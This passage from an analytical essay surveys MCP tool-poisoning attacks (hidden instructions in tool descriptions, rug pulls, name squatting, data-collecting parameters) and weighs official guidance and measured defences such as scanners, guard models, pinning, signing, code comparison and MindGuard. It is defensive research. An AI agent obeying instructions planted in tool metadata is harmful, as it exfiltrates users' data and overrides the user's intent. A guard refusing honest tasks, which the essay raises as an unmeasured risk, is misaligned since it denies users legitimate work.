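In June, Google published advice for developers of agents that use these tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). It lists "malicious manifests", tool definitions with hidden instructions, as one of two main dangers, and recommends scanning tool descriptions with a classifier before any tool runs. LangChain's maintainers considered this kind of check out of place in their library. Shaikh and Montaruli found that Google's own agent framework, the Agent Development Kit, was among those that passed descriptions on without checking them.

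Google can consistently trust a framework's servers while scanning the tools on a web page, because a developer has chosen the servers but not the tools. Google evidently considers scanning worthwhile when it can't assume trust. If rug pulls and stolen credentials make the developer's choice less reliable than it looks, scanning is worthwhile in frameworks for much the same reason.

Most of the Chrome guidance still concerns tool output. It advises agents to reject responses that are too long and to mark output as untrusted, or even encode it, so that the model treats it as data. Marking is hard to extend to tool definitions, because a model that refused to follow anything in a marked description would also ignore the instructions for using the tool correctly. StruQ and SecAlign would face the same problem.

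Part of the advice is that agents should assume a tool can change something, and ask the user for confirmation where needed, unless the tool's description or read-only annotation clearly indicates otherwise. But the website writes both the description and the annotation, so an agent that followed this rule literally would let an untrusted site decide whether the user gets a warning. This is hard to reconcile with the danger of malicious manifests.

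WebMCP is still experimental. A companion page from Chrome for Developers (2026), updated in September, links to an "Intent to Experiment". WebMCP's designers can still change the rules before many people depend on them, a chance that MCP's maintainers mostly missed.

### What the official guidance covers

In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers explained the rule that clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. As a compromise, they had called every annotation a hint, made distrust the default, and let each client weight hints according to the information it has about the server. They were less worried about the display title, calling it "just a display name with no trust implications". That may be true for the host's code, but it is doubtful for users, who may rely on the title when deciding whether to approve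 a tool.

The page about tools has no matching rule for descriptions, but the overview in the specification's 2025 versions advised treating "descriptions of tool behavior" as untrusted too, with annotations as its example. A developer could easily read that phrase as either including or excluding the main description field.

Even the rule for annotations depends on what "trusted" means. Microsoft and deepset regard a server as trusted once somebody has connected it. If every connected server is trusted, the rule never applies to the servers a host uses, so the host can follow it without being any more cautious.

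The MCP specification's current page about tools has several binding security requirements, including that servers must validate inputs and sanitise outputs. An individual's draft published through the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, overstates the gap by saying the specification has none. Shaikh and Montaruli make the narrower claim that nothing mandatory governs how a client handles descriptions, which is accurate for that page.

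Government guidance follows a similar pattern. The NSA's document mentions the danger of manipulated metadata, but under a heading about poisoned output. Its most detailed advice on filtering is to check output for length, forbidden keywords and signs of indirect prompt injection. None of its nine groups of recommendations covers inspecting tool descriptions. The closest are a strict code audit for new servers and a warning to be cautious with dynamic tool discovery when a tool's origin or authorisation isn't checked. The NSA also recommends signing messages, which would prove that a definition came from a particular server and wasn't altered on the way, but a malicious server could sign its own definitions.

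One of the NSA's examples suggests how a metadata problem can be recast as a more familiar one when another document cites it. The agency cites HiddenLayer's work on tool parameters for a case in which malformed messages let attackers run arbitrary commands. In Pearcy's account, the important tests involved ordinary parameters that had revealing names, and the model filled them in. Better checks for malformed messages wouldn't have stopped that.

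OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes tool poisoning as MCP03, the third entry in its list for MCP. The entry's summary covers compromised tools, plugins and "their outputs" together. A team could therefore filter outputs thoroughly and believe it had dealt with MCP03, while tool definitions still reached the model unchecked. The list is still in beta, so OWASP may yet separate definitions from outputs.

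The documents compare as follows:

| Source | Advice on tool definitions | Advice on tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol, page about tools | Distrust annotations unless the server is trusted | Servers must sanitise them and clients should validate them |
| NSA | Check the origin or authorisation of tools found dynamically | Filter for length, keywords and injected instructions |
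| OWASP, short MCP03 entry | Treats compromised tools as a risk | Treats outputs as part of the same risk |
| Microsoft, Azure guide | Scan every description and review every change | Watch tools for unexpected behaviour and connections |
| Chrome for Developers | Scan descriptions before any tool runs | Limit, mark and scan them |

Microsoft's Azure guide is the clearest about tool definitions, stating that descriptions "act as instructions". It also says that Azure has no single service dedicated to protecting MCP, so customers have to combine review by a model, an internal register of approved tools and controls on outgoing traffic. A large company can probably manage this, but someone who has just added a weather server to a coding assistant almost certainly won't.

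### Where published defences cluster

In *MCP-DPT* (April 2026), Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked where each defence belongs. They divided an MCP system into six layers: the model's provider, the host application, the client software, the server and its tools, the network, and the registries and supply chain. For each attack, they chose a primary layer, the earliest with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer in case the first fails. None of the six earlier MCP security studies they compared with their own made a particular party responsible for enforcement.

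Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted proposals and products from research and industry, and found that published defences concentrate on tools, with persistent gaps in the host, the network and the supply chain. Shaikh and Montaruli examined widely used frameworks and found that none checked tool descriptions. The two findings are compatible because researchers have designed checks for tool definitions, but the frameworks haven't adopted them.

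The map is a limited guide to priorities because Rostamzadeh and colleagues placed attacks according to who could stop them, not how often they happen or succeed. A gap on the map isn't necessarily where most of the harm occurs. Their choice of the earliest layer that can act is also a judgement. For example, a registry can screen a definition before anyone downloads it, but it can't check what a remote server sends the following week.

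Weak checking at the host matters most for the vendors' argument. The four popular hosts that Li and Gao tested in 2025 did little to check calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues regard the host as an especially good place for checks because it has access to the schemas, the model's proposed call and the state of the system, and it is the last point where a program can block the call. The MCP SDK's maintainers rely on the host for much the same reason.

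## Tests of defences

Researchers have tried to detect attacks by checking the wording of a tool definition, its origin, whether it matches the tool's code, and what the agent does after reading it. Any of these checks can miss an attack or block legitimate work, and several of the tests measured only missed attacks.

### Searching definitions for suspicious text

Ten days after describing tool poisoning, Invariant Labs released a scanner for it. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program finds the MCP servers in a user's configuration files, connects to them and fetches their tool descriptions. It then looks for hidden instructions and for descriptions that refer to another server's tools. Some checks run locally, while others send the tool names and descriptions to Invariant Labs, which also collects them for research.

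MCP-Scan has to start a local server to read its descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* points out that malicious startup code will therefore run before the scan has finished. In that study, MCP-Scan caught four of 120 servers. Only ten of the 120 represented poisoned tool metadata, the attack it was built to detect, so it probably caught about four of those ten. AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that uses a language model to read the server's files, also caught four of the ten. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50.

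Shaikh and Montaruli built a much simpler scanner, which flags a description if it contains a typical instruction (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded text, or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their own 45 attack scenarios and raised nine false alarms on 125 benign descriptions.

The rule about instructions accounted for every detection. Removing the rules about encoding and length would have cut the false alarms from nine to six without losing any detections. In the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed, the harmful text was either outside the description or worded in a way the rules didn't anticipate. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't rerun the agents with the scanner switched on, so they measured the share of scenarios detected, not how far the attack success rate would fall.

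A false alarm rate of 7.2% sounds low, but honest descriptions vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose that one description in 1,000 is poisoned. Then the chance that a flagged description really is poisoned is

P(poisoned | flagged) = (0.444 × 0.001) / (0.444 × 0.001 + 0.072 × 0.999) ≈ 0.6%

or about one alarm in 160. A registry couldn't sensibly block tools on that basis. Someone connecting ten tools, on the other hand, would get less than one false alarm on average, and could easily read the flagged description.

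Language models used as detectors have struggled to tell poisoned tool descriptions from honest ones, because honest descriptions contain instructions too. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) tested several existing detectors on 377 poisoned tools and 126 honest ones. PromptArmor, which asks a model to find injected instructions, flagged only 1.6% of the honest tools but missed 60.7% of the poisoned ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model given a simpler prompt, flagged every poisoned tool but also 91.3% of the honest ones. Two versions of DataSentinel, a model trained to detect prompt injection, missed 65% and 75% of the poisoned tools.

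### Guard models in COPEX

Birhan and colleagues put guard models into a working agent. A guard, in this case Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a piece of text and decides whether to allow it. One guard read the user's task before the agent started. Another read each tool's schema when the server registered it, and each tool response before it reached the agent. They tested eight attacks on four models, with five variants of each attack and one run per variant. Averaged over the four models, the attack success rates were:

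| Attack | No scanning | Task only | Schemas and responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema that doesn't match the tool's behaviour | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server-name squatting | 90% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Tool-name squatting | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Description demanding needless calls | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Description changing the user's values | 55% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Persuading the agent to reveal its tools | 95% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
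| Server adding tools after the start | 85% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Redirected network traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 80.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 41.2% |

The average fell by almost half, but the individual rows show that much of the fall had little to do with detecting bad metadata. The guard that received only the task eliminated the mismatched-schema attack. Since it had no schemas to inspect, it can only have done so by blocking the tasks, which ended the trials and counted as failed attacks. Server-name squatting fell to exactly 20% on all four models, as it would if the guard had blocked the same four tasks out of five each time. The guard that received the look-alike server's schemas didn't reduce squatting at all.

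In a squatting attack the server is malicious, so the guard was refusing the victim's requests. Those refusals may have been justified if the tasks involved something sensitive, such as credentials. But Birhan and colleagues report no trials with honest tasks and honest servers, and a guard that refused every request would have scored nearly perfectly. Their figures therefore can't distinguish a guard that recognises attacks from one that refuses too readily.

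Apart from the mismatched schemas, the guard for schemas and responses had its clearest success against servers that added tools after the start. However, its instructions gave almost this exact situation as an example of unsafe behaviour and named the same tool-listing call as in the attack. The guard might have done worse without that hint. It also checked schemas only at registration, so it would not have examined later changes to them.

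The two attacks that rely on text in tool descriptions are the most like tool poisoning. They succeeded 65% of the time on average without scanning and 65% with both guards. There is no sign that scanning helped against them, but with 20 trials per cell, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

### A guardrail that seemed to backfire

Liu and colleagues tested a filter based on Llama Guard, a model for screening conversations between people and AI systems. With the filter on, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this the "Firewall Fallacy" and suggest that the filter's instructions may have interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse.

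The rise is far too small to support that. With 160 runs per model (32 cases, five times each), 1.8 percentage points is about three runs. In round numbers, three attacks failed without the filter and none failed with it. If the filter made no difference at all, the chance that three failures spread randomly over 320 runs would all land on the same side is

2 × (160 × 159 × 158) / (320 × 319 × 318) ≈ 0.25

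A result like this would therefore occur by chance about one time in four. Repeated runs of the same case are also likely to have similar outcomes, which weakens the evidence further.

GPT-4o's fall of about 24 runs is more convincing, though it could come from only a few cases. The filter would produce a rate of 84.4% if it stopped five of the 32 cases every time and had no effect on the others. The filter seems to have been weak, which is reason enough not to rely on it, but there is no real evidence that it did harm.

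Changing the system prompt takes even less effort than adding a filter, and in one test it had a much larger effect. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, GPT-4o obeyed a server's poisoned tool metadata in all 15 trials when told only that it was a helpful agent. With Cursor's much more detailed system prompt, it obeyed once. But Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in Cursor itself, obeyed at least 93% of the time. A developer would have to test a new system prompt on each model, and again after each model update.

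### Pinning an approved definition

Pinning avoids the problem of interpreting a description, because it checks only whether the text has changed. It works like this:

1. When the user approves a tool, the host takes the whole definition, D₀, and computes a fingerprint, H(D₀). This is a short string that will almost certainly be different if even one character of the definition changes.
2. The host stores the fingerprint with the approval.
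3. Whenever the server sends the definition again, the host computes the fingerprint of the new version, H(Dₜ).
4. If H(Dₜ) = H(D₀), the host passes the definition to the model. Otherwise it withholds the tool or asks the user to approve the new text.

A host that pinned definitions would have detected Invariant's WhatsApp attack when the server changed its description on the second start. MCP-Scan has included a version of pinning since its release, but a scanner that runs only when the user asks will detect a change only then.

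Pinning can't protect against a tool that was poisoned from the start, because H(D₀) is then the fingerprint of the poisoned definition, and later comparisons only check whether that definition has changed. Invariant's original addition tool would have passed these checks, and so would the server that SANDWORM_MODE installed. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tool's code or its responses.

Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning but leave its evaluation to future work. Comparing a tool's current description with the pinned one hardly needs a trial, since the comparison is exact, but researchers would need to measure how people respond to the alerts. Honest developers also revise their descriptions, and a user who has approved ten harmless revisions may not read the eleventh. Hosts could make revisions easier to review by showing only the words that changed.

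### Signing definitions

A matching fingerprint shows that a definition hasn't changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (by Bhatt, Narajala and Habler) proposes adding a digital signature. The provider signs the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The client then compares the version and fingerprint with those the user last approved, and asks for approval again if either has changed.

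The proposal is presented as a defence against "tool poisoning", but it uses the term for a tool that impersonates a trusted one, which is squatting. Signatures address squatting if the client can reliably learn which key belongs to which company. They don't address hidden instructions, because an attacker can sign those too. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes the same limit for software in general, where a valid signature can cover hidden code.

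*ETDI* illustrates rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly makes it search the user's documents, without changing the version number. To detect such changes, *ETDI* suggests adding a fingerprint of the tool's programming interface to the signed definition. The fingerprint would reveal a new type of request or response, but the wallpaper tool could start reading documents without changing its interface, and the client would see the same valid signature. Preventing this would require enforced limits on which files the tool can open.

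*ETDI* requires a new version for any change to a tool, but its sample code is more lenient. If the content changes under an old version number, the code logs tampering and then asks the user whether to approve the tool anyway. Refusing the tool would make more sense, since an honest provider has no reason to break the rule.

### Refusing duplicate names

Pydantic AI refuses to register duplicate names, which lowered its attack success rate to 16.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. This rule completely blocked one tactic, ending 250 trials before the model had read anything, but did not affect the others. In the remaining 492 trials, attacks succeeded 123 times (25.0%), about the same rate as in most other frameworks.

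Rejecting duplicate tool names would also block legitimate tools, since a user who needed two of the many tools called `send_email` would get an error. A host could avoid the clash by adding the server's name to each tool's name, but the malicious definition would then reach the model. Pydantic AI got its low rate by keeping that definition away from the model, so allowing duplicates would lose most of the benefit unless the host also checked who ran each server.

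### Comparing a description with the code

One way to check a suspicious tool description is to compare it with what the tool does. Song and colleagues automated this with two prompts. They used the first to have a language model summarise the tool's code without relying on the description. They used the second to check whether the description matched the summary, counting any unsupported instruction or behaviour as a mismatch. If the code only adds two numbers, a description that mentions reading files should stand out.

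With Qwen3-14B as the checker, the method correctly classified 93.8% of the 503 tools. Three quarters of the tools were poisoned, so flagging every tool would have scored 75%, and the error rates are more informative. The method missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and flagged 12.7% of the honest ones. The paper's breakdown of 16 misses and 15 false alarms differs slightly from those rates. No text-only detector in the same test came close to the method on both measures.

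In 14 of the false alarms, the description was counted as honest but listed a feature, such as detailed analysis, that the benchmark's code only simulated. The checker was arguably right to flag these descriptions, since they overstated what the tools could do. A registry might even want such alarms, because exaggeration also gets a tool called more often.

The choice of checker makes a large difference. Phi-4 missed about as few attacks as Qwen3-14B but flagged 31% of the benign tools, and Mistral 7B missed 56% of the attacks. On two of the poisoned tools, the attack text diverted the Qwen checker, which then gave no verdict. Song and colleagues counted these as misses, though a host could treat a missing verdict as an alarm.

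*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a tool's description with one that a language model writes from the tool's code. The system first extracts the code that the tool actually uses, removes comments and shortens long names that might mislead the model. Once the model has written the description, the system runs the tool on sample tasks and deletes any claim that proves false.

Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools on 208 tasks. Agents with the rewritten descriptions completed 4.3% more tasks on average than agents with the originals, so the rewriting doesn't seem to have made the tools less useful. Each description took 25.7 seconds and $0.013 to produce. The rewriting mainly targeted misleading praise. It reduced how often agents chose inferior versions of a tool, to 18.8% for versions with one important function disabled and 14.5% for versions with two disabled. For versions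 that lacked only their security checks, the figure was 41.6%, so agents still chose an unsafe tool fairly often.

Ye and colleagues also let an attacker put misleading names in the code over 15 rounds. The attack's success rate moved between 44.7% and 67.4% with no steady rise, which they take as resilience. This is more reassuring in a choice between two equal tools, where chance would give 50%, than in most other settings, where an attack that works half the time is a serious problem.

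Both methods need the source code, so they are hard to use with a remote server, which normally sends only its definitions and may not run the code its owner has published. Both also assume that the code can be trusted. Ye and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools, but postmark-mcp and most of the malicious skills on ClawHub suggest otherwise. If the code steals data and the description presents this as a feature, the two will match.

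The two methods also leave schema fields unchecked. They examine or rewrite the description, but the description beside Kosman's parameter named after a private key was accurate. Detecting such a parameter would require extending the comparison to check whether the code has a legitimate use for each parameter.

### Tracing a call back to the text behind it

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, look inside the model instead. As a language model writes each word, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier parts of its context. Their system, MindGuard, uses those weights to estimate which text influenced a tool call. It groups the context into the user's request, each tool's definition and any earlier results, and considers the chosen tool and the values in the call separately. The influence of source s on part t of the call is the sum of the squared attention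 weights between them:

w(s, t) = Σ_{i∈t} Σ_{j∈s} A_ij²

Squaring reduces the effect of the many tiny weights that would otherwise add up to a misleading total. MindGuard also discards words that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then computes a ratio for every tool s that the agent did not call:

α(s, t) = w(s, t) / (w(user, t) + w(called tool, t))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipient in an email call gets a weight of 0.2 from the user's request, 0.3 from the email tool's definition and 0.4 from an addition tool that the agent isn't calling. The ratio for the addition tool is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. That tool should not affect who receives the email, so MindGuard raises an alarm if its threshold is below 0.8, and identifies the addition tool as the source.

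The researchers tested MindGuard on poisoned cases from MCPTox with models of up to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, at a strict threshold of 0.9, it caught 62 of the 68 hijacked calls (91.2%). It also flagged 0.9% of normal calls made with a poisoned tool present and none made without one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 caught every hijacked call but raised the false alarm rate to 38.9% with a poisoned tool present and 7.5% without one. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the tool responsible at least 95% of the time. It added less than a second per call and used no extra tokens.

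MindGuard achieves good results without needing a tool's source code, but it needs the model's attention weights. Someone running an open model can get them, but customers of Anthropic or OpenAI can't, so the provider would have to run the check for the most widely used models. The researchers acknowledge that attention is not strictly a cause of the model's choice and that they can't guarantee detection.

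MindGuard also looks only for influence from tools that the agent didn't call. This suits shadowing, but it doesn't cover a look-alike tool that the agent calls directly, or a parameter name that collects the conversation during an ordinary call. MindGuard could mistake honest cross-references for attacks, because a tool description that sensibly recommends another tool should influence the next call.

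MindGuard's designers also use it to explain a weakness in CaMeL, which tracks where each value in a plan came from. Suppose a CaMeL policy requires that an email's recipient come from the user. The planning model reads a poisoned tool definition and writes the attacker's address into the plan. CaMeL treats everything the planner writes as coming from the user, so the address passes. MindGuard could trace the address to the definition. This argument is based on CaMeL's rules, since the comparison experiments did not include CaMeL. A policy that checked the recipient against a list of approved addresses would not have this weakness, because it would not depend on who supplied the address.

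### Limiting what a call can do

A list of approved addresses works even if the host hasn't detected that a definition is poisoned. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that software should decide at each tool call whether the agent may take that action, on that target, with those values, for the person who gave it the task. A valid password or access token isn't enough, because a misled agent still holds its usual credentials.

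*ETDI* similarly proposes a policy engine that could also consider the time, the user's location or the agent's previous actions. Other controls, such as AgentBound, restrict a server's process and the destinations it can contact. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* points out that such controls govern whether an action may happen, not which items it carries. For example, an email to an approved colleague can still have the wrong file attached.

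Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test limits like these, but their results suggest roughly what one could do. A list of approved destinations on the ordinary server's web tools would have stopped all 742 attacks that reached the collecting server, including the 255 confirmed thefts. It would not have stopped the 1,067 calls to the malicious server's own tools. Preventing those would require restricting what the agent may read before it calls an untrusted server, or blocking calls to that server altogether.

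In the study, AG2 also limited attacks by accident, because it failed to complete most outgoing calls. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 as a secure framework on that basis, because the models still produced the malicious calls. If AG2 also fails to complete legitimate outgoing calls, the fault that kept its attack success rate to 4.6% also makes it less useful.

Deliberate limits have the same drawback. An agent that books travel has to contact websites that nobody listed in advance, so a list of allowed sites strict enough to give much protection would stop it working. Ye and colleagues consider it hard to write accurate policies for general tool use. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems are enforcement while the agent is running and accumulation, where each action is within the rules but the total is not. For example, an agent might be allowed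 to open any single customer's record but not to copy all of them one at a time.

Other systems check or reverse an agent's actions. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) lists VIGIL, which verifies an action before the agent commits to it, and MCPFixGen, which rolls back abnormal actions. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude agents obey a poisoned description, notice that the result contradicted the user's goal, and try to reverse it unprompted. They describe this as a promising second line of defence but don't report how often it happened. Reversal also doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a password.

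### The defences compared

| Defence | What it covers | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | Descriptions | Rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios | Flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions |
| Guard models in COPEX | User's task, schemas at registration, tool responses | 80.6% to 41.2% on eight attacks, with no change for the two in descriptions | Extra model calls; effect on honest tasks unknown |
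| Llama Guard filter | Text judged openly harmful | 99.7% to 84.4% on GPT-4o; no clear change on Gemini | Effect on honest tasks unknown |
| Detailed system prompt | The model's response to all metadata | 15 of 15 to 1 of 15 on GPT-4o | Little or no protection for three other models |
| Pinning | Any later change to a definition | Exact comparison, without attack trials | New approval after honest updates |
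| Signed definitions | Provider's identity and version | Design with demonstration code | Needs a trusted way to distribute keys |
| Refusing duplicate names | Tool names | Blocked 14 of 45 scenarios; overall rate 16.6% | Rejects honest tools with common names |
| Comparison with code | Descriptions | Missed 3.5% of poisoned tools | Flagged 12.7% of honest tools; needs source code |
| Rewriting from code | Descriptions | Fewer choices of inferior tools; 4.3% more tasks completed | $0.013 and 26 seconds per description; needs source code |
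| MindGuard | Definitions of tools the agent didn't call | Caught 91.2% of hijacked calls on Qwen3-8B | 0.9% false alarms; needs the model's internals |
| Limits on calls | Actions and destinations | No direct test | Someone must write the rules, which can block honest work |

The measured effects can't be ranked, because they are shares of different things, such as scenarios, tools and calls. The table is more useful for working out which defences apply to a given server. For example, a remote server might be malicious from its first day and keep its code private. Pinning would then have no benign version to compare against, a signature would only confirm the attacker's identity, and neither code-based method could be used. Users of a commercial model can't run MindGuard themselves. That leaves text scanning, the model's own resistance and limits on calls, and none of these studies tested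 the three together.
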